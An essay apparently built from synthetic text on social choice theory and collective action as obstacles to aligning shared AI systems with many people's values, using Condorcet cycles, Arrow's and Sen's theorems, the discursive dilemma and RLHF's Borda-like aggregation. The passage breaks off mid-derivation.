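# Collective-action problems and social-choice failures as obstacles to aligning AI with social values

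## Two ways a group can fail to get the AI it wants

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to. In practice, one system may serve many people who want different things from it, although discussions of alignment often consider only one person and one system. Serving many people raises questions that economists and political theorists have long studied. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision, deals with some of these questions. The theory of collective action deals with others, chiefly why groups whose members share a goal so often fail to reach it.

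A city's AI assistant can raise both kinds of question. In April 2026 Auckland, New Zealand, launched Ask Auckland Council, which runs on large language models, the kind of AI that writes text in reply to text. Residents can use it to report graffiti, roaming dogs, missed bin collections and noisy parties (Auckland Council, *New AI assistant for fast, easy problem reporting*, 2026). They had reported more than 4,000 problems through it by 20 June (Auckland Council, *Council AI tool saves Aucklanders up to nine minutes per request*, 2026).

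Suppose the council has a somewhat more ambitious assistant of this kind, free of technical faults, and lets residents decide how it should answer risky questions, such as one from someone who wants to saw off a branch close to a power line. The residents' views may conflict in such a way that every possible answer would lose a vote to some other answer, which leaves the assistant with no group preference to follow. Or suppose that council crews go first to whatever residents mark as urgent. Everyone would be better off if people kept that label for emergencies, but each resident can get a missed bin emptied sooner by calling it urgent. Once they all do so, a fallen power line has to wait in the same queue as the missed bins. These residents agree completely about what they want, but their individual incentives lead them to act in ways that prevent it, and an assistant that faithfully passes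 on every request contributes to the problem.

Workplaces have shared assistants too. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes AI agents that a whole team can use, in ChatGPT or in the messaging program Slack. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers train language models mostly on conversations with a single user, so the models have no built-in way to tell several people's instructions apart. They tested 26 models on situations such as a chief executive ordering a halt to a project that an engineer wants to continue, and the models often failed to keep their priorities stable. These tests had a right answer because Yang and colleagues gave every simulated user a level of authority from 1 to 10, and the user with the higher level was supposed to win any conflict. The residents of a city have no such ranking,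 so somebody has to choose a way to combine what they want.

### Majorities that go in a circle

Social choice theorists call any such procedure an aggregation rule. It turns individual preferences into a collective ranking or choice. Majority voting is the obvious candidate. In the example of the branch near the power line, suppose the assistant has three possible replies: it can refuse, explain how to do the job with a warning, or explain it without one. The residents fall into three groups of equal size.

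| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | refusal | warned answer | plain answer |
| Group 2 | warned answer | plain answer | refusal |
| Group 3 | plain answer | refusal | warned answer |

All three groups have reasonable preferences. Group 1 worries about injuries. Group 2 wants people to have the information and thinks a warning helps. Group 3 can't stand hedged advice and would rather the assistant send people to a professional if it won't speak plainly.

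If the residents vote on the replies two at a time, refusal beats the warned answer, because groups 1 and 3 prefer it. The warned answer beats the plain answer with the votes of groups 1 and 2. But the plain answer beats refusal with the votes of groups 2 and 3, contrary to what the first two results suggest. This is a Condorcet cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Social Choice Theory*, List gives the same three-way split in abstract form and concludes that majority preferences can be irrational even when every individual's preferences are rational.

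Whatever the assistant replies, then, two thirds of the residents would have preferred one particular alternative. Holding the votes in sequence does produce a winner, but the winner depends on the order. If the council first puts refusal against the warned answer and then puts the winner against the plain answer, the plain answer wins. If it starts with the warned answer against the plain one and then puts the winner against refusal, refusal wins. The reply left out of the first vote always wins, so the official who sets the agenda decides the outcome.

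Groups can disagree without producing a cycle. If group 3 swapped its last two choices, ranking the plain answer first, the warned answer second and refusal third, the warned answer would beat each of the others by two to one. Two of the three groups would still miss their first choice, but the city would have a coherent preference that the assistant could follow. The original example proves that cycles are possible, but surveys are needed to find out how often they occur in real opinions about AI.

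### Training on the judgments of people who disagree

Developers of language models face the same difficulty during training. The best-known method for teaching a model what people approve of is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a human annotator picks the better one. The developer uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores any reply and tends to give higher scores to the replies annotators preferred. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

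Each reply gets one score, which is the same for everybody. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that this treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a single right answer. This does little harm where people mostly agree, but where they differ, fitting the score aggregates their preferences in a way that closely resembles an eighteenth-century voting rule.

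Scores cannot represent a cycle of majority preferences, because if refusal scores above the warned answer, and the warned answer above the plain one, refusal must also score above the plain answer. Suppose the annotators come in equal numbers from the three groups and compare every pair of replies equally often. Each reply then wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and loses two thirds with the other, so the standard fitting method gives all three the same score. Training on those scores leaves the relative chances of the three replies unchanged, even though every comparison had a two-to-one majority.

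### When free riding pays

The residents who call every bin urgent already agree, so a better voting rule would not help them. Economists study their situation with the public-goods game. Five people hold 20 tokens each. Everyone decides how many to put into a common pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among all five, including those who put in nothing. If all five contribute everything, the pot of 100 becomes 200 and each person gets 40. If nobody contributes, each person still has 20. If one person contributes nothing while the other four contribute everything, the pot of 80 becomes 160 and each person gets 32. The four contributors end with 32 tokens each, while the holdout also keeps the original 20 and ends with 52.

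| Others who contribute everything | Payoff from contributing everything | Payoff from contributing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 20 |
| 1 | 16 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 44 |
| 4 | 40 | 52 |

In every row, a person gets 12 more tokens by holding back. But if all five people hold back, each gets 20 tokens (the top right corner) instead of the 40 they could have had.

In general, let *n* people start with *e* tokens each, let person *i* contribute *c<sub>i</sub>*, and let the organiser multiply the pot by *m*. Person *i* then receives

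$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{m}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j$$

A player who puts one more token in the pot gets back *m/n*, which is 0.4 in the example. Free riding, or enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it, is therefore profitable whenever *m* is smaller than *n*. The group as a whole gains from contributions whenever *m* is larger than 1. When both conditions hold (1 < *m* < *n*), the group is in a social dilemma, in which each member does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, even though all of them would do better if everyone cooperated. The incentive to free ride is stronger in larger groups. With a hundred players and contributions still doubled, full cooperation still gives everyone 40, but a player gets back only 0.02 from each token they contribute.

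People do not always follow these incentives. Garrett Cullity, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, stresses that people want others to think well of them and want to think well of themselves, which inclines them to contribute. They also hate being the sucker who contributes while others don't, which inclines them to hold back. Free riding in real life does not always have the strict structure of the game, in which holding back is the better choice whatever the others do. A taxpayer among millions may gain by not paying for the police, but in a town with no police the same person might gladly join a neighbourhood patrol.

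A small change in the rules turns the game into a coordination problem, in which cooperating is best if the others cooperate too. The organiser now doubles and shares the pot only if all five players pay in full, and otherwise confiscates it. A player who expects the other four to pay does best by paying as well, which earns 40 tokens instead of 20. A player who expects anyone else to hold back does best by keeping the 20, because paying would leave nothing. Five believable promises to pay are enough to solve this problem. They don't solve the original game, because a player who is certain that the other four will pay still gains 12 tokens by holding back. That game needs different payoffs, such as a fine of more than 12 tokens for anyone who holds back.

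Writers differ on whether a coordination problem counts as a collective-action problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the two because coordination problems result from missing information and collective-action problems from conflicting interests. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville 2021), a summary of a primer de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, counts both as collective-action problems. It gives the development of a common AI platform as an example of coordination and a race between developers as an example of diverging interests. The wider usage suits AI better, because an outsider who sees nobody cooperating often cannot tell whether the cause is missing information or conflicting interests. In this wider sense, a collective-action problem is any situation in which all members of a group would gain if all cooperated, but each gains by not cooperating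 or is afraid to cooperate alone.

### Origins of the two theories

List reports that Ramon Llull proposed deciding elections by pairwise majority votes in the Middle Ages. The Marquis de Condorcet published his paradox in 1785, in an essay on the mathematics of majority decisions, and argued over voting methods with Jean-Charles de Borda. The modern theory begins with the American economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved around 1950 that such problems are not limited to majority voting.

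David Hume gave the classic statement of the free-rider problem in 1739–40, when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea from Hume to the game theorists Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in 1950 formalised the two-person social dilemma now known as the prisoner's dilemma. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) was the first book devoted to the subject. Olson argued that nobody can predict what a group will do by adding up its members' interests, and that small, tightly knit groups tend to get their way against large, loose majorities. In 1968 Garrett Hardin described the tragedy of the commons, in which people with free access to a pasture or a fishery use it up. In response, Elinor Ostrom's *Governing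 the Commons* (1990) presented fieldwork on communities that had managed such resources themselves, without state regulation or private ownership.

### Direct and social alignment

The residents of Auckland use their city's assistant, but the council operates it. Korinek and Balwit (2022) use this difference in *Aligned with Whom* to distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues its operator's goals, whatever the effect on others, and social alignment if it pursues goals that take account of everyone its actions affect.

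Two examples show the difference between direct and social alignment. Ted builds a system that screens job applicants' résumés. He wants it to be free of racial bias, so he leaves race out of the training data, but the system finds names, addresses and schools that correlate with race and produces biased hiring decisions. Direct alignment has failed because the system does not do what Ted wanted. Mark builds a recommender that maximises engagement on a social network. He learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation and does not change course. The system does what Mark built it to do, but at everybody else's expense, which is a failure of social alignment.

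Korinek and Balwit then retell Mark's story, but this time the polarisation dismays him. The system and its effects are the same, so an auditor who looked only at the recommender could not tell the two versions apart. But the case now counts as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal.

Polarisation is an externality in this example, a harm or benefit of an action that falls on people who had no part in it. An externality alone does not make a collective-action problem. If Mark gets all the gain and others suffer all the harm, he loses nothing by carrying on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about climate change, where old and rich people burn the fuel and young and poor people will mostly suffer the harm. Suppose instead that ten networks compete, and all ten owners live in the country they are polarising. Each would accept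 a duller feed if the other nine did the same, but would lose users by going first, so the owners are in another public-goods game.

Korinek and Balwit name two conditions for the two kinds of alignment to coincide. Society must have a complete set of preferences over everything the system might do, and it must build and control the system itself. The three groups of residents violate the first condition, and Mark violates the second because he controls the recommender and answers to nobody for its effects.

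Because no real society meets the first condition, Korinek and Balwit use a weaker standard. People who cannot rank every option may still agree on some comparisons, and a system counts as socially aligned as long as it does not go against those. On the branch question, the three groups do not agree unanimously about any pair of replies, so all three replies pass. Instructions that would electrocute the reader fail because everyone ranks them last. Korinek and Balwit would also count near-universal agreement, which is sensible, but if two thirds is enough, the cycle returns and every reply goes against something that counts as society's preference. With three options, any threshold above two thirds prevents cycles, because each resident can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle. Preventing the longer cycles that are possible with more options requires a higher threshold.

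If the bar for agreement is high, the test doesn't settle the questions people argue about most, and the operator remains free to decide them. Korinek and Balwit add that agreement usually shrinks as a group grows. The same test could therefore guide a small club's assistant fairly well but give very little guidance for a model that serves people in every country.

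## Impossibility theorems and what they imply for AI

Majority voting produced the residents' cycle over the branch question. Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule that prevents such cycles must give up something else that most people would want from a fair procedure. Amartya Sen found a similar limit on protecting personal choices, and Christian List and Philip Pettit found one for groups that vote on principles. Some writers go further than the theorems and conclude that nobody can align an AI system with everyone by democratic means.

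### Arrow's theorem

Arrow wanted a rule that takes each person's ranking of some fixed options and returns one ranking for the group. The rule may use only the order of people's preferences, not their strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
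- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everybody else wants.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two, and not on where anyone places a third.

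With three or more options and a finite group of at least two people, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting violates only the social ordering condition, because it can produce a cycle.

The proof uses the same cycle to eliminate every other rule. Suppose some coalition of residents can make the city rank the warned answer above the plain answer even when everyone else wants the reverse. Let its members rank the warned answer first, the plain answer second and refusal third. Let everyone else put the plain answer first and order the other two as they like. The city then ranks the warned answer above the plain one, because the coalition can force that result, and the plain answer above refusal, because everyone agrees on that. To avoid a cycle, the city must also rank the warned answer above refusal. By independence, this result can depend only on how people rank those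 two replies, and the outsiders could rank them either way. So the coalition can also make the city rank the warned answer above refusal, whatever the others prefer. Repeating the argument with the replies in other positions shows that the coalition decides the ranking of every pair.

Suppose that groups 1 and 2 from the branch question together have this power. Both prefer the warned answer to the plain one, so the city does too. If the city ranks the warned answer above refusal, it has followed group 2 against groups 1 and 3, which both prefer refusal. If the city ranks refusal level with the warned answer or higher, it must also rank refusal above the plain answer. It has then followed group 1 against groups 2 and 3, which both prefer the plain answer. Either way, one of the two groups has the power by itself. The whole population has this power by the Pareto condition, and the same argument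 can split any coalition of two or more people. Repeating it leaves the power with a single person, who is a dictator.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Arrow's conditions do not reserve any choices for individuals to make alone. In 1970, Sen added a very mild condition that does, called minimal liberalism. As *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) sets it out, at least two people must each have one pair of options on which their own preference decides the outcome, such as two options that differ only in the colour of their own wallpaper. Sen proved that no rule for all possible preferences can satisfy minimal liberalism, respect unanimous preferences and avoid cycles. His proof does not use Arrow's independence condition.

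*A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) retells Sen's own example of a prude, a lewd man and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A shared assistant can cause the same problem. Suppose it can swear when talking to Ruth, to Leo or to neither. Ruth dislikes crude language and thinks it brings out the worst in Leo, so if the assistant must swear at all, she would rather it did so with her. Leo enjoys crude language, but he would enjoy Ruth having to listen to it even more.

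| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | neither | Ruth only | Leo only |
| Leo | Ruth only | Leo only | neither |

If Ruth and Leo can each decide how the assistant talks to them, "neither" beats "Ruth only" because Ruth prefers it, and "Leo only" beats "neither" because Leo prefers it. But both prefer "Ruth only" to "Leo only", so every option loses to another.

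The assistant could also swear with both, which Leo would like best and Ruth least. Adding this option turns the paradox into a social dilemma. Whatever the other chooses, Ruth does better with a polite assistant and Leo does better with a crude one. They therefore end up with "Leo only", although both prefer "Ruth only".

The conflict depends on people caring what the assistant says to somebody else. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses a narrower liberal condition, under which a person decides only where nobody else's utility is at stake. A group can satisfy both that condition and a Pareto condition for options that involve no uncertainty. An assistant that followed only the narrower condition would avoid Sen's paradox, but it would have no rule for cases where people object, often with good reason, to what a chatbot tells teenagers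 or voters.

### When a set of principles contradicts itself

Some developers replace part of the human feedback with a constitution, a written list of principles that a model uses to judge possible replies. Suppose Ruth, Leo and their neighbour Hana draft one for the city and vote on each line separately.

| | The assistant refuses requests that could get someone killed | Advice on cutting a branch near a power line could get someone killed | The assistant answers questions about cutting such branches |
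|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | yes | yes | no |
| Leo | yes | no | yes |
| Hana | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each drafter is consistent. Leo accepts the rule about deadly requests but thinks this request is harmless, while Hana sees the danger but wants adults to have the information anyway. Yet all three lines pass by two votes to one, and they contradict each other.

In the discursive dilemma, most judges may find that there was a valid contract, and most may find that the defendant broke it, while most also find the defendant not liable, even though the first two findings together imply liability. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces the dilemma to work on courts by Kornhauser and Sager in 1986. List and Pettit gave the problem its first mathematical treatment in 2002 and proved that it extends beyond majority voting. For propositions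 linked in this way, no rule can accept every combination of consistent judgments, count all people equally, treat all propositions alike and still guarantee a complete and consistent result.

Majority voting gives consistent results if every contradiction in the list comes down to two lines that clash directly, a condition logicians call the median property. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, and a consistent person does not vote for both sides of a direct clash. Three majorities need not share a member, as the table shows, so a group can approve three lines that are inconsistent together. According to *Judgment aggregation in non-classical logics* (2017), this problem persists in any logic that conservatively extends classical logic, so the drafters could not escape it by writing their principles in a richer formal language.

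The drafters could vote on fewer lines, but whoever chose which lines to vote on would then determine the assistant's reply. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes the two options that List and Pettit identified. In a premise-based procedure, the drafters vote on the two general statements and deduce the rest. The assistant then refuses, although two of the three drafters want it to answer. In a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the branch question. The assistant then answers, although a majority supports each of the two general statements, which together imply that it should refuse.

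If nobody picks one, the model that applies the constitution has to resolve the conflict. Even a consistent list of principles can leave the model a lot of discretion, because several principles may apply to the same pair of replies and favour different replies. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) proposes measuring this discretion by keeping the principles fixed and comparing the decisions of a language model that reads the whole constitution with those of simple explicit procedures, such as a majority vote among the principles or deferring to the most accurate principle that applies. Where the decisions differ, the constitution's text did not determine which reply to prefer.

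### Mishra's case against universal alignment

Mishra (2023) applies the theorems of Arrow and Sen to RLHF in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, treating annotators as voters and model outputs as the options. He concludes from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model while treating all annotators equally. Sen's theorem leads him to conclude that a democratically trained model will always violate some users' private ethical preferences, and that universal alignment by RLHF is therefore impossible. He recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for particular groups of users.

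Mishra's illustration of Sen's theorem does not produce the inconsistency he claims. Two annotators judge three statements about a political party: that it is fascist (1), that it is not (2), and that the matter is complicated (3). Annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2 and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respecting individual preferences means ranking 3 above 1 and 2 above 3. But those two comparisons give the ranking 2, 3, 1, which has no cycle. It also keeps 3 above 1, the only comparison on which A and B agree. Sen's theorem is sound, and Ruth and Leo's preferences do produce the conflict.

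Mishra's general conclusion fails for a different reason. Sen's theorem proves that every rule leads to a conflict for some combination of preferences. It does not prove that the conflict arises with the preferences people actually have, still less Mishra's claim that a model must be misaligned with every user in some respect. Building models for particular groups does not escape the theorems, which apply even to groups of two, and it helps only if the members of a narrower group have more similar preferences.

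Standard RLHF meets four of Arrow's conditions in the simplest setting, where every annotator compares every pair of replies equally often. It can handle any pattern of disagreement, its scores always form a ranking, a reply that everyone prefers to another gets the higher score, and no single annotator determines the ranking. It violates independence, because the reward model in effect applies the Borda rule, which ranks options by their total wins against other options across all voters. Adding or removing a reply from the comparisons can therefore change which of two other replies scores higher. This is a real but tolerable defect, and Arrow's theorem implies only that some such defect was unavoidable.

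RLHF also violates minimal liberalism, since it lets no annotator decide any question alone. Developers can give individuals some of that control outside the reward model, for instance by letting users choose how the assistant talks to them.

### How training differs from an election

Real training differs from an election more than this simple setting suggests. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) sets out the main differences.

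| | Voting | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Options | a fixed, finite list | all possible prompts and replies |
| Participants | a fixed set of voters, who often rank every option | annotators, perhaps unrepresentative, who each compare a few pairs |
| Result | one winner or a few | a score for any reply, including replies that nobody has rated |
| Test of success | properties of the rule, or how much people benefit from the winner | accuracy on new prompts and replies |

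Dai and Fleisig distinguish two tasks that the reward model performs at once. It must combine the judgments of people who disagree and predict judgments about text that nobody has rated. They argue that research on RLHF has concentrated almost entirely on prediction, which makes sense only if annotators do not seriously disagree.

Some conditions from voting theory have no clear meaning for a reward model. For example, one condition requires that an option ranked first by a majority win, but training does not pick a single winner. Other conditions, such as unanimity, need rewriting. In Dai and Fleisig's version, if everyone in the population prefers one reply to another by more than some margin, the reward model must score it higher by more than that margin. This must hold even for people who were never asked and replies that no annotator saw. A reward model that generalises badly can therefore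 fail the condition even if everyone agrees about everything, and Arrow's theorem does not cover this kind of failure.

They also warn against concluding from Arrow's theorem that democracy based on direct public input is untenable, since the properties a procedure should have depend on the decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, go further and recommend that developers use social choice theory as a guide. RLHF already aggregates people's judgments, in a way they consider opaque or flawed, and choosing the rule deliberately would probably produce a fairer system, more accurate feedback on factual questions and wider public acceptance. Designers can also use the impossibility theorems to rule out unattainable combinations of properties in advance.

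*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), for example, presents a training method designed to meet a set of compatible conditions. These include Pareto efficiency and a form of proportionality between groups of evaluators. They also require that moving a reply up in people's rankings never makes the model less likely to give it. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, which concerns one particular set of conditions.

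### What each escape costs

Conitzer and colleagues conclude from the decades of work after Arrow that a designer who has only rankings as input must weaken independence to avoid dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes. Many rules then become available, but they can disagree, as they do in the paper's example of 23 voters ranking three options.

| | 4 voters | 4 voters | 9 voters | 4 voters | 2 voters |
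|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

Three reasonable voting rules each pick a different winner from the same ballots. The Borda rule gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, and ranked pairs drops the narrowest, A's win over B, so B wins.

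The Borda result also illustrates a violation of independence. If two of the nine voters in the middle column moved A from third place to second, C would lose two points and B would win, even though no voter had changed their relative ranking of B and C.

Another way to avoid impossibility is to stop requiring the rule to handle every combination of rankings. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie along a line, such as temperature or cost, and each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with such preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adding one imaginary voter with a fixed ranking extends this result to even numbers of voters.

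The replies to the branch question seem to lie on a line from refusal, through an answer with a warning, to a plain answer. But Group 3 prefers both ends to the middle, so the groups' preferences are not single-peaked along that line. Reordering the replies would not make them single-peaked, because single-peaked preferences over three options never rank the middle one last, and in the cycle each reply is ranked last by one of the groups. List and colleagues found in 2013 that discussion sometimes brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked. But replies differ in tone, risk, accuracy and political slant at once, and a developer who assumes they lie on a single line is deciding for everyone which difference matters.

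Information about the strength of preferences offers a third way out. John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that under certain assumptions the group's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, state the theorem for an AI system. Each person's choices among uncertain prospects must obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and so must the system's. All people must share the same beliefs about how likely things are. And if everyone prefers one prospect to another, the system must prefer it too. Then for every outcome *x*,

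$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

where the weights do not depend on *x*. Suppose the three equal groups in the branch question have the following utilities, and all weights are 1.

| | Refusal | Warned answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Group 3 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 18 | 19 | 15 |

The cycle is gone and the warned answer wins. However, a person's utilities have no natural unit. Putting group 3 on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 10 describes the same preferences, but raises the total for refusal to 26 and for the plain answer to 25, so refusal wins. Harsanyi's theorem does not determine how one person's strength of feeling compares with another's, so somebody has to decide. He argued separately for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial judge should imagine having an equal chance of being anyone, but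 this still presupposes a common unit. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense, so he allowed only rankings.

The assistant could also choose its reply by lottery. Conitzer and colleagues observe that language models already respond with some randomness, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair to one side. Giving each reply to the branch question a one-third chance treats the three groups alike, while more refined rules, such as maximal lotteries, set the chances from the majorities. With equal chances, however, a third of the people who ask get instructions without a warning, and a person who asks twice may get two different answers. Listing several answers avoids the randomness, but an assistant cannot both refuse and include the instructions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists maximal lotteries among several methods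 that make the aggregation rule more explicit, and describes some of this work as not yet settled practice.

Finally, the group could do without a full ranking. A mild version allows ties to be intransitive, so that refusal ties with the warned answer and the warned answer ties with the plain one, but the plain answer still beats refusal. Allan Gibbard showed that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, this leads to an oligarchy, a set of people whose unanimous preferences always prevail and each of whom can veto any strict preference of the group. If the set is small, the rule is hardly democratic. If it includes everyone, the group has a strict preference only where nobody objects, which leaves the operator about as free as Korinek and Balwit's weaker standard does.

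### Who counts

All these rules combine the views of a given list of people. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that before a system can follow society's views, its designers must decide whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them.

How values are measured can change the result even for one person. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car would speed if it learned from her behaviour, but save energy if it gave her a questionnaire. A review of 41 studies of how people value the future found annual discount rates ranging from minus 6 percent, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing. Some people also hold values that they refuse to trade off against anything. When such values conflict, a rule based on strength of preference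 has to compare two infinite quantities.

Before anyone's preferences can be aggregated, someone must decide who has standing, meaning whose interests count. A car that learns only from its occupants leaves out everyone who breathes its exhaust. The decision also affects children under 15, who make up about a quarter of humanity, and future generations, who cannot answer surveys. A farm robot that learns only from people may treat livestock as badly as people do. If AI systems had standing, copies of them could outnumber everyone else.

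No aggregation rule can settle who has standing, because it needs a list of participants before it can produce a result. Even a vote on who may vote needs an initial list of voters. Baum's example is women's suffrage in the United States, which men voted to grant. Arrow's framework also takes the set of people as given. Some lists are easier to defend than others, but defending one requires an argument about who deserves a say. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of Baum's follow-up work, notes that people could also manipulate the outcome by changing the population, for example through fertility policy or genocide.

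Seth Baum concludes that the moral case for having AI follow society's aggregate views is weak, because designers who want to leave ethics to society must still make large ethical choices themselves. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) explicitly side with him against Conitzer and colleagues. In their view, aggregating people's opinions only moves the moral decisions to a less visible place.

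The two camps disagree less than this suggests. Conitzer and colleagues list the choice of who gives feedback among their open questions and suggest ways to select representative panels. They start from the people a system affects, which is already one answer to the question of standing. Baum concedes that building in a fixed ethical theory raises similar problems, because the designer must still decide whether it covers animals or future people. His argument shows that social choice cannot be morally neutral, but it does not show that designers would do better by deciding alone.

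### The objection to preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that preferences are the right thing to combine. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have no settled way to trade one value against another. And annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless, rather than report what they want for themselves.

Combining people's answers can miss important claims and harms. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that produces copyrighted stories, and most say yes. A count of those answers may measure enjoyment fairly well, but it leaves out the claims of the copyright holders, who might deserve a veto. Similarly, if most annotators do not notice a certain kind of demeaning language, a model trained on majority judgments about harm will learn to produce it.

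Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as the standards for a good assistant, and to have the affected people negotiate those standards. They expect many systems with different standards rather than a single system that maximises humanity's total satisfaction. Such a system would require impossible calculations, and no developer would have an incentive to build it.

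But people disagree about standards as well. Ruth, Leo and Hana voted on standards, not on their own convenience, and still produced a contradiction. Conitzer and colleagues note that social choice theory already covers judgments and grades as well as preferences. Requiring all the negotiators to agree gives each of them a veto and may leave the hardest questions open, while letting a majority decide brings back the discursive dilemma.

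Much of the objection still holds despite the reply. People who want very different things may still agree on how a librarian or a nurse should behave, which would leave fewer questions to vote on. The objection also gives designers a reason to ask annotators clearer questions, since no rule for combining answers can correct for asking the wrong question. But when the answers conflict, someone still has to choose a rule.

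### From a theorem to a real system

Impossibility theorems hold regardless of the technology. Even a more capable model cannot find a rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions for three or more replies, because no such rule exists. If a developer claimed to have one, an auditor could reject the claim without running any tests, then ask which condition the procedure violates and who is worse off as a result.

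The theorems establish that these failures can occur, but not how often. If three people rank three options at random, without ties, a majority cycle appears in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6 percent. If three drafters in the constitution example each toss a coin for each of the two general statements and deduce the third line consistently, the contradiction appears in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9 percent. Real opinions are not random, so the true rates could be much lower or higher. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) argues for studying how likely contradictions are under more realistic assumptions, which researchers had long done for voting but neglected for judgments.

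The theorems also do not measure harm. A cycle over whether to give dangerous instructions could matter a great deal, while one among three polite ways to decline a request would matter little. Judging a particular assistant requires knowing what its users think, which replies the developer compared, and what happens to people when the rule goes against them, and the theorems do not provide these facts.

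## How training on human feedback settles disagreement

A short proof shows that RLHF in effect applies the Borda rule. This is why a reply can lose its lead when somebody adds a reworded copy of its rival.

Suppose five annotators compare two replies to the question about the branch near a power line. Reply X declines and gives the power company's number. Reply Y explains how to do the job and includes a warning. Three annotators prefer X and two prefer Y.

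### From comparisons to scores

Developers usually assume that comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply *y* has a score *r(y)*, and the chance that an annotator prefers *y* to *z* depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\bigl(r(y)-r(z)\bigr) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}}$$

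Equal scores give each reply an even chance. A lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring reply an 88 percent chance.

To find the scores, the developer adds up a penalty, or loss, over all the comparisons. If an annotator chose *y* over *z*, the penalty is

$$\log\bigl(1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}\bigr)$$

This is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if *y* leads by 2 points and 2.13 if *y* trails by 2. The developer chooses the scores that make the total smallest. With only X and Y to compare, X leads by 0.41, which corresponds to a 60 percent chance of winning and matches the annotators' split.

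We now add Y2, a slightly clumsier wording of Y that everyone ranks just below Y. Three annotators rank the replies X, Y, Y2, and the other two rank them Y, Y2, X. The table gives each reply's wins and the scores that minimise the loss, with Y2's score set to zero.

| | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Y2 | Total wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1.24 |
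| Y | 2 | – | 5 | 7 | 1.55 |
| Y2 | 2 | 0 | – | 2 | 0 |

X still beats each of the others by three votes to two, but Y now has the highest score. According to the fitted scores, an annotator would prefer Y to X 58 percent of the time, but the true figure is 40 percent.

### Why the scores follow the Borda rule

The total wins in the table are Borda scores, and they put the replies in the same order as the fitted scores. To see why this always happens, suppose the annotators compare every pair equally often, and let *p(y, z)* be the share who prefer *y* to *z*. A small increase in *r(y)* changes the total loss in proportion to

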